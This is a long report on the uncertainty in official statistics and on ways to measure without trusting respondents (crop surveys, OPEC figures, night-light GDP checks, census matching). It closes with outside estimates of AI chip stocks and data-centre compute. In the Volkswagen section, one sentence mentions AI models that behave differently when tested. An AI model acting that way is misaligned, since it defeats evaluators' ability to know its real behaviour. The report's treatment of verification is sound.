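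BLS's interval covers part of the permanent uncertainty in the job count, while an interval from past revisions mainly covers transitory uncertainty. Neither covers conceptual uncertainty. An agency that printed both as "90% intervals" without further explanation would encourage readers to make an invalid comparison.

Agencies have practical reasons for not stating uncertainty. They often can't calculate the total error, and users ask them for clear, simple numbers. They also worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. In 1963 the economist Oskar Morgenstern suggested that statistical offices feared losing their funding if they raised too many doubts about their own work. Manski has often heard economists say that the public can't cope with uncertainty.

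Total error is hard to calculate, and readers may mistake a margin that covers only part of it for the whole. This is a serious objection to publishing margins of error, but an agency can answer it by stating what the margin covers. Experiments can test whether ranges damage trust or confuse people.

### Do ranges cost an agency trust?

The main evidence is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). It reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531.

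In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text said only that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and another added that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Readers then rated their trust in the number from 1 to 7. The average was 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The fall with the range was not statistically significant. The sentence also reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, from 4.55 to 4.19, while the range left it almost unchanged at 4.58.

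The third experiment compared seven ways of expressing uncertainty about a fall in unemployment. Putting the word "estimated" before the number did not make readers think it less certain. The letters "p" and "e" that European agencies attach to figures may have no more effect on the general public, though the experiment did not test them. A range after the central figure made the number seem less certain without significantly reducing trust in it. A range without a central figure reduced trust, as did a plus-or-minus margin.

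Another experiment used figures on migration to the UK, which divides opinion more than unemployment does. Again, only the explicit sentence reduced trust in the number. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less overall but did not react differently to the uncertainty.

Van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments and expressed each effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

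| Effect, compared with no mention of uncertainty | Range with central figure | Sentence saying the figure is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Ranges therefore reduce trust slightly, in the number more than in the agency. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because someone who thought a figure was exact and learns that it isn't should rely on it a little less.

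Readers of a real article about unemployment on the BBC website saw the rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain (*d* = 0.19) and had no significant effect on trust in the number or the statisticians. These readers had chosen to answer a survey and already trusted the statisticians, so the result may not hold for a more suspicious audience.

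Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, and adding a sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence significantly reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. The range is proportionally wider than Epoch AI's interval for Google DeepMind's chips, so a very wide range need not ruin an agency's reputation.

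However, Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. In their own experiments, stating uncertainty never increased trust, so agencies shouldn't expect to gain trust by doing it.

### Do readers understand the range?

A reader may notice a range without taking in how wide it is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some readers and doubled it for others, but the width had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. Readers had nothing to compare the range with, so they may not have known whether it was wide or narrow.

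Kerr and colleagues found an even weaker response in a further study of 2,309 people in the UK. Some read that about 555 people a day had died of COVID-19 in the past week, and others also saw a range of 439 to 698. Both groups rated the number almost equally certain. The range did not reduce trust in this case, but readers also seem to have learned very little from it.

The BBC article reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. The range around the new figure, 3.7% to 4.1%, included the earlier rate, so a careful reader would have doubted the rise. The survey asked how certain the figure seemed, but not the more practical question of whether unemployment had really gone up.

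Galvão and Mitchell tested understanding more directly. They showed people the latest British GDP figure in 2018, when growth was steady at 1.5%, and again in 2020, when GDP had fallen by 21.7%. More than 3,000 adults took part in 2018 and more than 4,000 in 2020, in groups of about 500. One group saw something close to the ONS's usual announcement. Others saw verbal warnings or numerical displays, including a 60% interval, a shaded strip and a bell curve.

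The participants then had to judge, for example, how likely it was that growth had been between 1.2% and 1.8%. The correct answer was "quite unlikely", about 30%. Most people expected some error even when they saw only the single number, which counts against the idea that the public takes GDP at face value, but many of their guesses about its size were far off. Numerical displays brought the guesses closer to the record of revisions than verbal warnings did, and did not reduce trust in the ONS. An earlier version of the paper, Galvão and Mitchell (2021), singled out intervals, shaded strips and bell curves as especially useful.

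People who knew about the economy and already trusted the ONS made the best use of the numerical displays. The conditions were also easier than in ordinary news reading, because participants could look at the display while they answered. The answers counted as correct depended on the assumed bell curve. In 2020 Galvão and Mitchell kept its standard deviation at 0.8 points, although they expected the pandemic to cause larger revisions than usual, so a participant who gave a wider range than theirs may have judged the uncertainty better.

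### What agencies print, and what they could print

In the UK, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Approaches to communicating uncertainty in the statistical system* (2022) assessed what statistics producers said about uncertainty and where they said it. Even an accurate range may reach almost no readers if it appears deep in a technical document. The Office encouraged chief statisticians to review how they present uncertainty in all their publications.

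Under the UK's Code of Practice, producers are now expected to explain the uncertainty and limitations of their figures. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Public confidence and use of statistics* (2026) found that practice had improved somewhat but was still inconsistent. It praised the Scottish census office for explaining uncertainty well. The regulator had also intervened over a modelled estimate in the UK's COVID-19 inquiry, because people could read too much into it without enough caveats. Its *Guidance on the Standards for the Public Use of Statistics* (2025) says the regulator addresses misuse of figures in public debate mainly by investigating individual concerns.

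A 2015 BLS article put the range in its headline, *Employment up 118,000 to 328,000 in April (90 percent certainty)*, and gave the central estimate of 223,000 in the first sentence. The experiments suggest putting the central figure in the headline too, as in "Employment up 223,000 (range 118,000 to 328,000)". That format has done little to reduce trust in most tests.

For an AI figure, the agency should also say briefly what the range covers, such as "allows for late returns but not for false ones". The experiments did not test such labels, so their effect on readers is unknown. A vague warning that the number "could be higher or lower" is the worst choice, because it reduces trust more and gives readers no idea of the size of the error. Explaining the reason for the uncertainty may help. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment on British GDP in which a warning that new data would probably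 lead to a revision did not reduce trust in the source.

The evidence on trust is more consistent than the evidence on understanding, but it is narrow. The two large sets of trust experiments share several researchers. Those experiments and the GDP trials all used data from 2020 or earlier, mostly from the UK, and measured reactions straight after reading. None followed readers until the agency revised the number, so they cannot show whether publishing a range in advance protects an agency's reputation when a large revision comes.

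## How have agencies measured things without trusting the people measured?

Confidence intervals do not account for false answers, so an agency that suspects its respondents are giving them needs evidence from another source. Governments and researchers have found such evidence for corn harvests, car exhaust, oil output, economic growth and population, though every method has had its own problems.

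### Why people report wrong figures

The obvious reason not to trust the people measured is that they may have an *incentive* to misreport. The members of OPEC, an organisation of oil-exporting countries, agree limits on their output, so a country that pumps more than its share has a reason to under-report its output. An AI developer might overstate its stock of chips to impress investors, or understate it if a treaty limited how many it could hold.

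*Loose definitions* can make a total inaccurate even when everyone reports honestly. One oil producer may include condensate, a light liquid that comes up with natural gas, while another counts only crude oil. Similarly, one AI company could report only the chips it owns, while another also counts those it rents.

Answers can be wrong through *ignorance* when an agency asks too early or asks the wrong person. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) asks farmers in August what corn yield they expect, weeks before most harvest. *A model-based approach to forecasting corn and soybean yields* describes such early answers as close to opinion, because farmers have so little information to base them on.

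Farmers now reply to these surveys less often, according to Bloomberg's *Corn Soars After USDA Cuts American Yield in Another Surprise* (2026). If the farmers who don't reply have had worse harvests than the others, the survey average will be too high.

Most official statistics still depend on what respondents report. According to USDA's 2026 budget notes, its National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS) regularly surveys thousands of farms and agricultural businesses, which answer in confidence. Confidentiality gives respondents less reason to lie, because competitors will not see their answers. The law requires people to answer some surveys, which reduces nonresponse. Agencies also check answers against other records, as BLS does when it compares its payroll survey with employers' unemployment insurance returns.

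These safeguards work best with many respondents, because one false answer in a sample of several thousand farmers barely changes the national average. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so one false answer could badly distort the total.

An agency that can't rely on respondents has four other routes.

| Route | Example | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Counting corn in sampled plots; testing car exhaust | Access to the thing itself, under conditions its owner cannot predict | The owner prepares for the test, or the agency mishandles the data |
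| Third-party records | Trade publications' estimates of oil output | Outsiders who can see the activity and gain nothing by misreporting it | The outsiders rely on the producer, or on one another |
| Physical traces | Satellite images of lights at night | A known and stable link between the trace and the quantity | The link differs between places or changes over time |
| Second independent count | A survey that checks the census | Two counts that miss people for unrelated reasons | Both counts miss the same people |

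### Counting plants instead of asking farmers

NASS forecasts the corn yield, in bushels per acre, every month from August until the harvest. The August forecast uses farmers' expectations, and NASS adds physical counts of plants and ears in September (Ibendahl, 2026, *A Pre- and Post-Report Look at the 2026 U.S. Corn Yield*). NASS calls these counts its *objective yield survey*.

For its September 2025 forecast, NASS sampled 7,600 farmers and took 3,090 field samples of corn and soybeans (Prillaman 2025, *September Crop Production*). The fieldwork took about a week, and the survey of farmers finished on 9 September, three days before NASS published the forecast. In November, NASS sampled 6,692 farmers and took the same number of field samples as in September (Boyle 2025, *November Crop Production*).

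Field staff called enumerators mark out small plots in the sampled fields and count the plants and ears. Once the corn is ripe, they also pick and weigh some of the ears. NASS can then calculate the yield:

Yield per acre = ears per acre × grain weight per ear − grain lost in harvesting

Suppose a field has 28,000 ears per acre and each holds 0.38 pounds of grain. That makes 10,640 pounds per acre, or 190 bushels at 56 pounds each. If the harvesting machine leaves 4 of those bushels on the ground, the yield is 186 bushels per acre.

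In September the kernels have not fully formed, so NASS counts the ears but has to estimate their final weight from past averages. Its early field forecasts will therefore be wrong if the weather makes this year's ears unusually light.

In an early trial in ten states, the yield estimated from physical counts in plots was 21.8 bushels per acre, while the official estimate, which relied on farmers' reports, was 16.4. Staff then searched the fields after harvest and found about 2 bushels per acre left on the ground. Subtracting this loss left 19.8 bushels, so the official estimate was still about 17% lower.

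The field survey may also be biased, though. *A model-based approach to forecasting corn and soybean yields* reports that the field survey's results tend to be higher than the end-of-season yield, while farmers' forecasts tend to be lower. NASS's statisticians know about both biases and weigh the two surveys together to set a single published yield. But the end-of-season yield comes largely from asking farmers what they harvested. If farmers still understate their crop then, the field survey is less biased than it looks.

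NASS estimates total production by multiplying yield by area, so an error in the area makes the estimate wrong even if the ears are counted carefully. For the area, it can use records from another USDA agency, because farmers in several government programmes must report each year how they use all their cropland. It also studies satellite images of the main corn-growing region. Even so, USDA drew criticism for sharp upward revisions to its estimates of the area planted with corn in 2025, according to Reuters' *USDA to launch AI tool to check crop production data after errors* (2026).

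The yield figures were wrong in September 2026, although the enumerators had done their work properly. Reuters reports that a computer file incorrectly combined their data on irrigated and non-irrigated corn. The error mainly affected Nebraska and Kansas, which irrigate more of their fields than most states. NASS raised Nebraska's September yield from 177 to 182 bushels per acre and lowered Kansas's by about 2%. Lance Honig, who chairs the board that sets the estimates, said proper validation should have caught the mistake.

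Farmers were angry because corn prices had fallen after the October forecast. *Ohio Corn & Wheat demands transparency after costly USDA data error* (Ohio's Country Journal, 2026) quotes a growers' association that called the error unacceptable. But the error may not have caused their losses. NASS kept its October estimate of the national yield at 181.2 bushels even after correcting the September data, which implies that the mistake had little effect on the October forecast.

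Sending people into fields is also expensive. AgWeb's *NASS Discontinues County Estimates For Crops And Livestock and July Cattle Report* says that NASS eliminated its field survey of cotton because of budget constraints. In a 2026 filing, NASS listed cotton again, alongside corn, soybeans and winter wheat. An agency that measures directly needs steady funding, because if it skips even one season, it has to rely on respondents for that season.

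### A test the carmaker could predict

Unlike a cornfield, a car can be designed to behave differently when it is being tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful air pollutants.

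Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's explanation that the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory, a car runs on rollers and follows a set pattern of speeds while the steering wheel hardly moves. Few real journeys look like that, so the software could reliably detect the test.

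Carmakers ran most of the checks on cars already in use, but the EPA also tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory in Michigan. Neither programme found the software Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests. Testing more cars in the same way would not have helped, because the software responded to the test procedure regardless of who ran it.

The discovery came from outside government. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, both on the road and in the laboratory. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so ordinary driving alone could not explain the two Volkswagens' high readings.

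A faulty part could also have caused these readings, so they did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says that the results led state and federal regulators to investigate further and demand an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained the software. The researchers could find the discrepancy with equipment they controlled, but it took regulators with legal powers to get Volkswagen to explain it.

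Later that month the EPA told manufacturers that it might add tests designed to find such devices. A carmaker can't program a car to recognise a test without knowing the test's conditions. But if the conditions change from year to year, a change in the results may reflect the test rather than the cars. An agency could keep a fixed test for comparison over time, run varied tests beside it, and investigate if the results differ widely. It would need the same precaution with AI models that behave differently when tested.

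### Asking someone other than the producer

Enumerators and test equipment cannot easily get into another country's oil fields, so OPEC publishes two sets of output figures in its monthly report. The first, *direct communications*, contains the numbers that member governments send in. The second, *secondary sources*, averages estimates by outside organisations such as trade publications and energy consultancies. These organisations draw on tanker movements, refinery activity and industry contacts.

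Argus Media's *Opec sticks to oil demand forecasts* (2026) reports that OPEC and its allies produced 42.448 million barrels of crude a day in January 2026, 439,000 fewer than in December. The figure is an average from secondary sources, which are outside sources that include Argus.

Having both figures lets readers look for discrepancies. Suppose a country has a limit of 1 million barrels a day and reports exactly that, while secondary sources put its output at 1.08 million. The gap of 80,000 barrels doesn't show that the country lied, because some of the outside sources may have counted condensate that the country left out. But a country producing above its limit has an incentive to underreport, which would create a gap in this direction. If the gap appeared month after month, the first thing to check would be whether the definitions differed. If the country sent no figure, the outside estimate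 would still be available.

Secondary sources are better at detecting large changes than small ones. They put OPEC members' output at 28.46 million barrels a day in October 2025, up 33,000 from September, according to Informist Media's *OPEC retains 2026 demand growth view of 1.4 mln bpd*. That rise is about 0.1% of the total, which is probably less than the error in the estimates. Newsquawk reported an increase of about 1.4 million barrels a day for OPEC and its allies between June and July 2026. Estimation error alone is very unlikely to explain an increase that large.

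Averaging several sources reduces error only if their errors differ. If every source follows the same tankers, all of them will miss oil that a country refines at home or moves on ships that hide their location. Some sources may also speak to the same officials, in which case the average partly reflects what those officials report about their own country.

It also matters who chooses the sources. OPEC and its allies decide which organisations enter the average, and in 2022 they dropped the International Energy Agency, which represents mainly oil-consuming countries. A third party gives much weaker protection when the producers can replace it. An agency that estimated the number of AI chips from suppliers' sales records would have to choose the suppliers itself and check whether any of them relied on the AI companies for their figures.

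### Lights seen from space

Some activities leave a trace that anyone with the right instrument can record. Richer places generally use more light at night, and satellites have photographed that light for decades. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite images to test whether authoritarian governments exaggerate economic growth.

Martinez did not try to read a country's GDP directly from its lights. He compared the growth in light with the growth in GDP that governments reported between 1992 and 2013. In simplified form, the comparison is:

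Democracies: reported growth = β × growth in light

Autocracies: reported growth = (β + γ) × growth in light

Here β is the reported growth that goes with each unit of extra light in democracies, and γ is the additional reported growth in autocracies. If extra light reflects the same true growth everywhere, and democracies report honestly, the exaggeration is γ divided by β. For example, if 10% more light went with reported growth of 3% in democracies and 4.05% in autocracies, the exaggeration would be 1.05 ÷ 3, or 35%.

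Martinez's main estimate is that autocracies overstate their growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's research summary, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, gives the example of an autocracy that grows by 2% and reports 2.7%.

The main objection is that extra light may not indicate the same amount of economic growth in both kinds of country. An autocracy that grew through industries using little light would appear to exaggerate even if its figures were honest. A country still extending its electricity network might also look different from one where everybody already had power. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), Martinez checked differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and the quality of statistical offices, and found that none of them explained the result.

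Such checks can only rule out explanations that the researcher has thought of and has data on. The timing of the gap is more persuasive, because the gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth, before elections and after a country lost its eligibility for foreign aid. Differences in street lighting would not normally widen the gap before elections.

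In the Harris School of Public Policy's interview *Luis Martinez exposes way dictators exaggerate economic performance*, Martinez says that autocracies avoid inflating figures that others can check, such as international trade, which trading partners also record. The excess is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, parts of GDP for which no outsider has a matching record. If he is right, the mere existence of a third party's records can deter misreporting.

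The 35% figure is less certain than the finding that autocracies exaggerate. It would be too low if democracies also inflated their growth, because Martinez used them as the honest baseline. The satellites of that period also could not distinguish bright areas from very bright ones, so they missed some growth in large cities. The estimate is also an average across many countries and years, so dividing one autocracy's reported growth by 1.35 would not give its true growth. That government may have reported honestly or exaggerated far more. A physical trace such as heat or power use would have the same limitation for a single AI company unless someone first measured how that company's equipment produces it.

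### Counting the population twice

The US Census Bureau checks its census with another count of its own. After each recent census it has carried out a *post-enumeration survey*, which visits a sample of areas independently and asks who lived there on census day. The Bureau then matches the people in the survey with those in the census, a method called *dual-system estimation*, as the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2024) explains. The basic formula is:

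Estimated population = census count × survey count ÷ people found in both

Suppose the census correctly counts 900 people in an area. The survey finds 500 people there, 450 of whom also appear in the census, so the census found 90% of the people in the survey. If it found the same share of everyone else, the area's population is 900 × 500 ÷ 450, or 1,000, and the census missed 100 people. Neither count has to be complete to make this estimate.

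Checking a census by matching it against a separate survey works only if people who avoid the census are no more likely than others to avoid the survey. If people who distrust the government refuse to answer both, the matches will make the census look more complete than it was. The survey also leaves out remote parts of Alaska and people in group quarters, such as prisons and nursing homes.

For this reason the Bureau also estimates the population from records instead of interviews. A U.S. Census Bureau (2022) presentation describes how it combines data on births, deaths, international migration and enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Someone who never answers an interviewer may still have a birth certificate. But migration is hard to measure and is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate.

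In 2020 neither check found a significant error in the total population. Errors in opposite directions had partly cancelled out. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022) reports that the survey found significant errors in 14 states and none in the other 36 or in Washington, DC. The Bureau's *2020 Census Coverage Estimates From the Post-Enumeration Survey* (2022) estimates that the census missed a net 5.04% of the population of Arkansas, with a 90% interval from 1.40% to 8.68%. So the survey gives strong evidence that the census undercounted Arkansas, but only a rough estimate of the size of the undercount.

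The errors also varied between groups. A U.S. Census Bureau (2022) release reported a net undercount of 3.30% for Black Americans. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) found that differences in coverage between groups had grown since 2010, even though the national total was close to the estimates in both years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* reports that surveys since 1990 have repeatedly found undercounts of young children, renters and Hispanic people, among others. An accurate total is therefore poor evidence that its parts are accurate, so a second count of AI chips would need to check individual companies as well as the industry total.

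The survey cannot show why the census missed people in a particular state. The Bureau also does not use it to change the census count. It left Arkansas's official 2020 population unchanged and published the estimated error separately. BLS, by contrast, adjusts its payroll figures to the annual benchmark.

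## How much AI compute can be counted from outside the companies?

A large stock of AI chips is hard to hide because the owner has to buy the chips, put them in a building and cool them. The chips also come from few suppliers. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

Epoch AI estimates the stock of AI chips from chip sellers' revenue and from data centres. It can usually estimate sales of a type of chip to within a factor of about 1.5, and the power capacity of a large data centre to within a factor of about 1.4. It has more trouble finding out who uses the chips.

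### Counting chips as companies sell them

Chip companies do not regularly publish how many AI chips they sell. Nvidia, the largest seller, does report its revenue from computing products every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue between the types of chip and then by their prices:

Chips sold = revenue from that type of chip ÷ average price

Epoch AI assumes a price of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip for Nvidia's GB200 systems. At those prices, every $10 billion of revenue from them would represent 238,000 to 303,000 chips.

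The inputs vary in quality. Nvidia reports its own annual revenue, and auditors check it. The split between types of chip comes mostly from executives' comments to investors, which are not audited, and the prices come from analysts and the press.

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through Broadcom. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and related parts in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. Since the price of each chip is secret, Epoch AI estimates what it costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the mix of models, because $12 billion would buy about 2.9 million of the cheaper v6e chips or only 1 million of the newer v7.

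For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and the broker Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. If so, its figure could be correct but mislead readers who don't know which chips it includes.

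For most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The database counts chips that buyers have received, including some they have not yet switched on. It does not subtract chips that owners have retired, though this probably matters little while most of the stock is only a few years old.

### How the estimates compared with later disclosures

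Nvidia and Amazon have each given a few totals against which outsiders can check the method.

| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% |

Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia's main Hopper chips agrees with Nvidia's own total partly because Epoch adjusted its assumptions to fit that total. After fixing a bug in its code, Epoch found that its estimate had risen above Nvidia's figure. It then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the estimate back almost to where it had been. Trusting Nvidia's disclosure over an uncertain price was reasonable, but the agreement is not a fully independent test of Epoch's method.

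Amazon's disclosure is a better test because Epoch AI published its estimate first, in early January 2026, and Amazon gave its own figure on 5 February. Epoch AI had started from two large data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic and guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips they held. That guess was too low, which made the estimated total 1.8 times too high. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's figure, which is probably more accurate but is self-reported.

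A government body that obtained unit sales from the chip suppliers would not need the price assumptions. It would still have to check the suppliers' figures and make sure they all defined a sale the same way. Amazon, for example, said its 1.4 million chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running.

### Finding and measuring the buildings

Epoch AI learns of new data centres from company announcements, news reports and other databases, and then looks for them in satellite images. Analysts can tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse by its large cooling fans, rows of backup generators and nearby electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images are enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. To count the fans, analysts need images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

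The fans matter because the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how many chips can run at once. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the most electricity the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

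One building at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, the model estimates 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The flow of cooling water given in a permit for the site implies about 212 megawatts.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 100 megawatts probably has between 71 and 140. Where another estimate was available, the figure from Epoch AI's model was between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those other estimates, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the model would be for an unfamiliar building.

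Large mistakes usually come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Its model also can't handle Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images. An official series would need such instructions so that two analysts looking at the same roof would count the same equipment.

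Permits provide some information that the images don't. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel backup generators pollute the air, and the application lists the number and power of these generators. Their total capacity can indicate how much power the site needs, because builders often install enough to run all of it. Epoch AI finds that this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Some local governments don't put permits online, and the plans in a permit can change.

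Grid connections are less dependable as evidence of current capacity. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) describes a data-centre announcement as a claim on power and land that may never turn into consumption. Grid records can also miss power that a site already uses. According to Cleanview, a company that tracks such projects, SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, gets electricity from gas turbines at a former power station across the state line in Mississippi.

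Company accounts offer a rough check. Epoch AI assumes that each gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. Sriram (2026) reported in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* that SpaceX put $16.4 billion into AI in the third quarter of 2026. At Epoch AI's rate, that would pay for about 430 megawatts. The spending figure would not show when the capacity came into use, since a company can pay for equipment long before or after switching it on.

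Outside evidence and company statements have each been used to correct the other. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but a satellite image published by Epoch AI showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Satellite images can also show a finished building before the chips inside are switched on. Epoch AI had estimated that Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that OpenAI uses, reached 600 megawatts on 1 April. Later that month, a post by Oracle, which runs the site, implied that only 200 megawatts were operating, and Epoch AI moved its date for reaching 600 megawatts to late May.

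### From megawatts to chips at Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the site's IT power at 946 megawatts from June 2026. Converting that figure to H100-equivalents takes two more steps, and each adds uncertainty.

The number of chips in a data center can be estimated by dividing its power capacity by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the servers and networks. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that Stargate Abilene added 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips and 206 megawatts on 1 November, or about 2.04 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's figures for the three groups of chips at Colossus 2 imply between 2.1 and 2.3 kilowatts per chip, so a range of 2.0 to 2.3 kilowatts seems reasonable.

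The second step is to multiply the number of chips by each chip's computing rate. The new chips at Abilene added 255,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.53 per chip. Chips outside Nvidia's combined GB200 and GB300 systems are rated about 10% lower, which would make the figure 2.3 per chip.

| Step | Calculation | Central value | Range from this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | Epoch AI's estimate, within a factor of 1.4 | 946 MW | 676 to 1,324 MW |
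| Number of chips | 946 MW ÷ 2.04 kW | 463,000 | 411,000 to 473,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 463,000 × 2.53 | 1.17 million | 1.06 to 1.17 million |

The site would have 0.68 million H100-equivalents if all three values were at the unfavourable end of their ranges, and 1.67 million if all were at the favourable end. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about power.

Epoch AI's own figure is a little lower, at 1.11 million, because SpaceX identified its chips in its IPO documents: two groups of 110,000 and a third of at least 220,000. Epoch AI's figure is those 440,000 chips multiplied by 2.53.

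The 946-megawatt figure also appears to come from SpaceX. The same filing lists the three groups' power as 210, 220 and over 400 megawatts, or about 830 in total. Epoch AI normally adds 14% for other computing equipment, which would bring the total to 946. So the headline estimate for this site is largely self-reported, and the satellite work serves as a check.

The check is still useful. Epoch AI estimated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900. The cooling estimate alone gives 416,000 chips, or 1.05 million H100-equivalents, about 5% below the published figure. That agreement would be stronger evidence if the analysts had made their estimate before they saw the filing.

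A second comparison uses SpaceX's total compute capacity, which Fortune (2026) reported was 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates 340 megawatts for the older Memphis site, which brings the estimated total for the two sites to 1,286 megawatts, about 8% less than SpaceX's figure. This is weak confirmation unless SpaceX defines "compute capacity". If the company included cooling, the comparable total from Epoch AI would be as high as 1.8 gigawatts.

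Any such figure goes out of date quickly. On 27 November, Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Three days later, it listed the data center at 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents.

Converting power to compute is much less certain when the owner has not named the chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed its view of which chips Huawei had installed at a data centre in Wuhu, China. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts, but its estimate of the compute fell 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Another Huawei site, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, had about 18% of the power that Epoch AI then listed for Colossus 2 but only 7% of the compute. A government that compared countries by the electricity their data centres use would badly overestimate the compute of those with less efficient chips.

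The H100-equivalent compares chips by their makers' stated top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI calls this measure an imperfect proxy for real performance. A chip with a high rated speed can still run a large model slowly if it has too little memory.

### How errors combine

Suppose an analyst's estimate of a site's power could be off by 20%, the power per chip by 15% and the computing rate by 25%. If the three errors are independent, they will partly cancel more often than they all point the same way. The usual approximation is to add their squares and take the square root:

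Combined error = √(20² + 15² + 25²) = √1,250 ≈ 35%

Adding the errors directly would give 60%, which would be right only if all three were at their limits in the same direction.

Errors also cancel between sites, but only if the sites do not share them. Imagine 100 data centres of equal size, each with an independent error of 35%. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the error in the total will be only about 3.5%. Now suppose the analyst also uses the wrong allowance for servers and networks, which makes every estimate 10% too high. Nothing cancels that error:

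Error in the total = √(shared error² + independent error² ÷ number of sites)

= √(10² + 35² ÷ 100) ≈ 10.6%

With 1,000 sites, the error would still be about 10.1%. Once the shared error dominates, measuring more data centres in the same way barely reduces the total error. The agency would do better to get the true power use of a few typical servers.

Shared errors of this kind are realistic. When Epoch AI's data-centre method lacks better data, it multiplies a chip's own power by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and other equipment. Epoch AI's separate database of chip clusters uses 1.82, based on an older Nvidia server. For the same power and chips, using 1.82 instead of 1.74 would lower the estimated number of chips at every site by about 4%.

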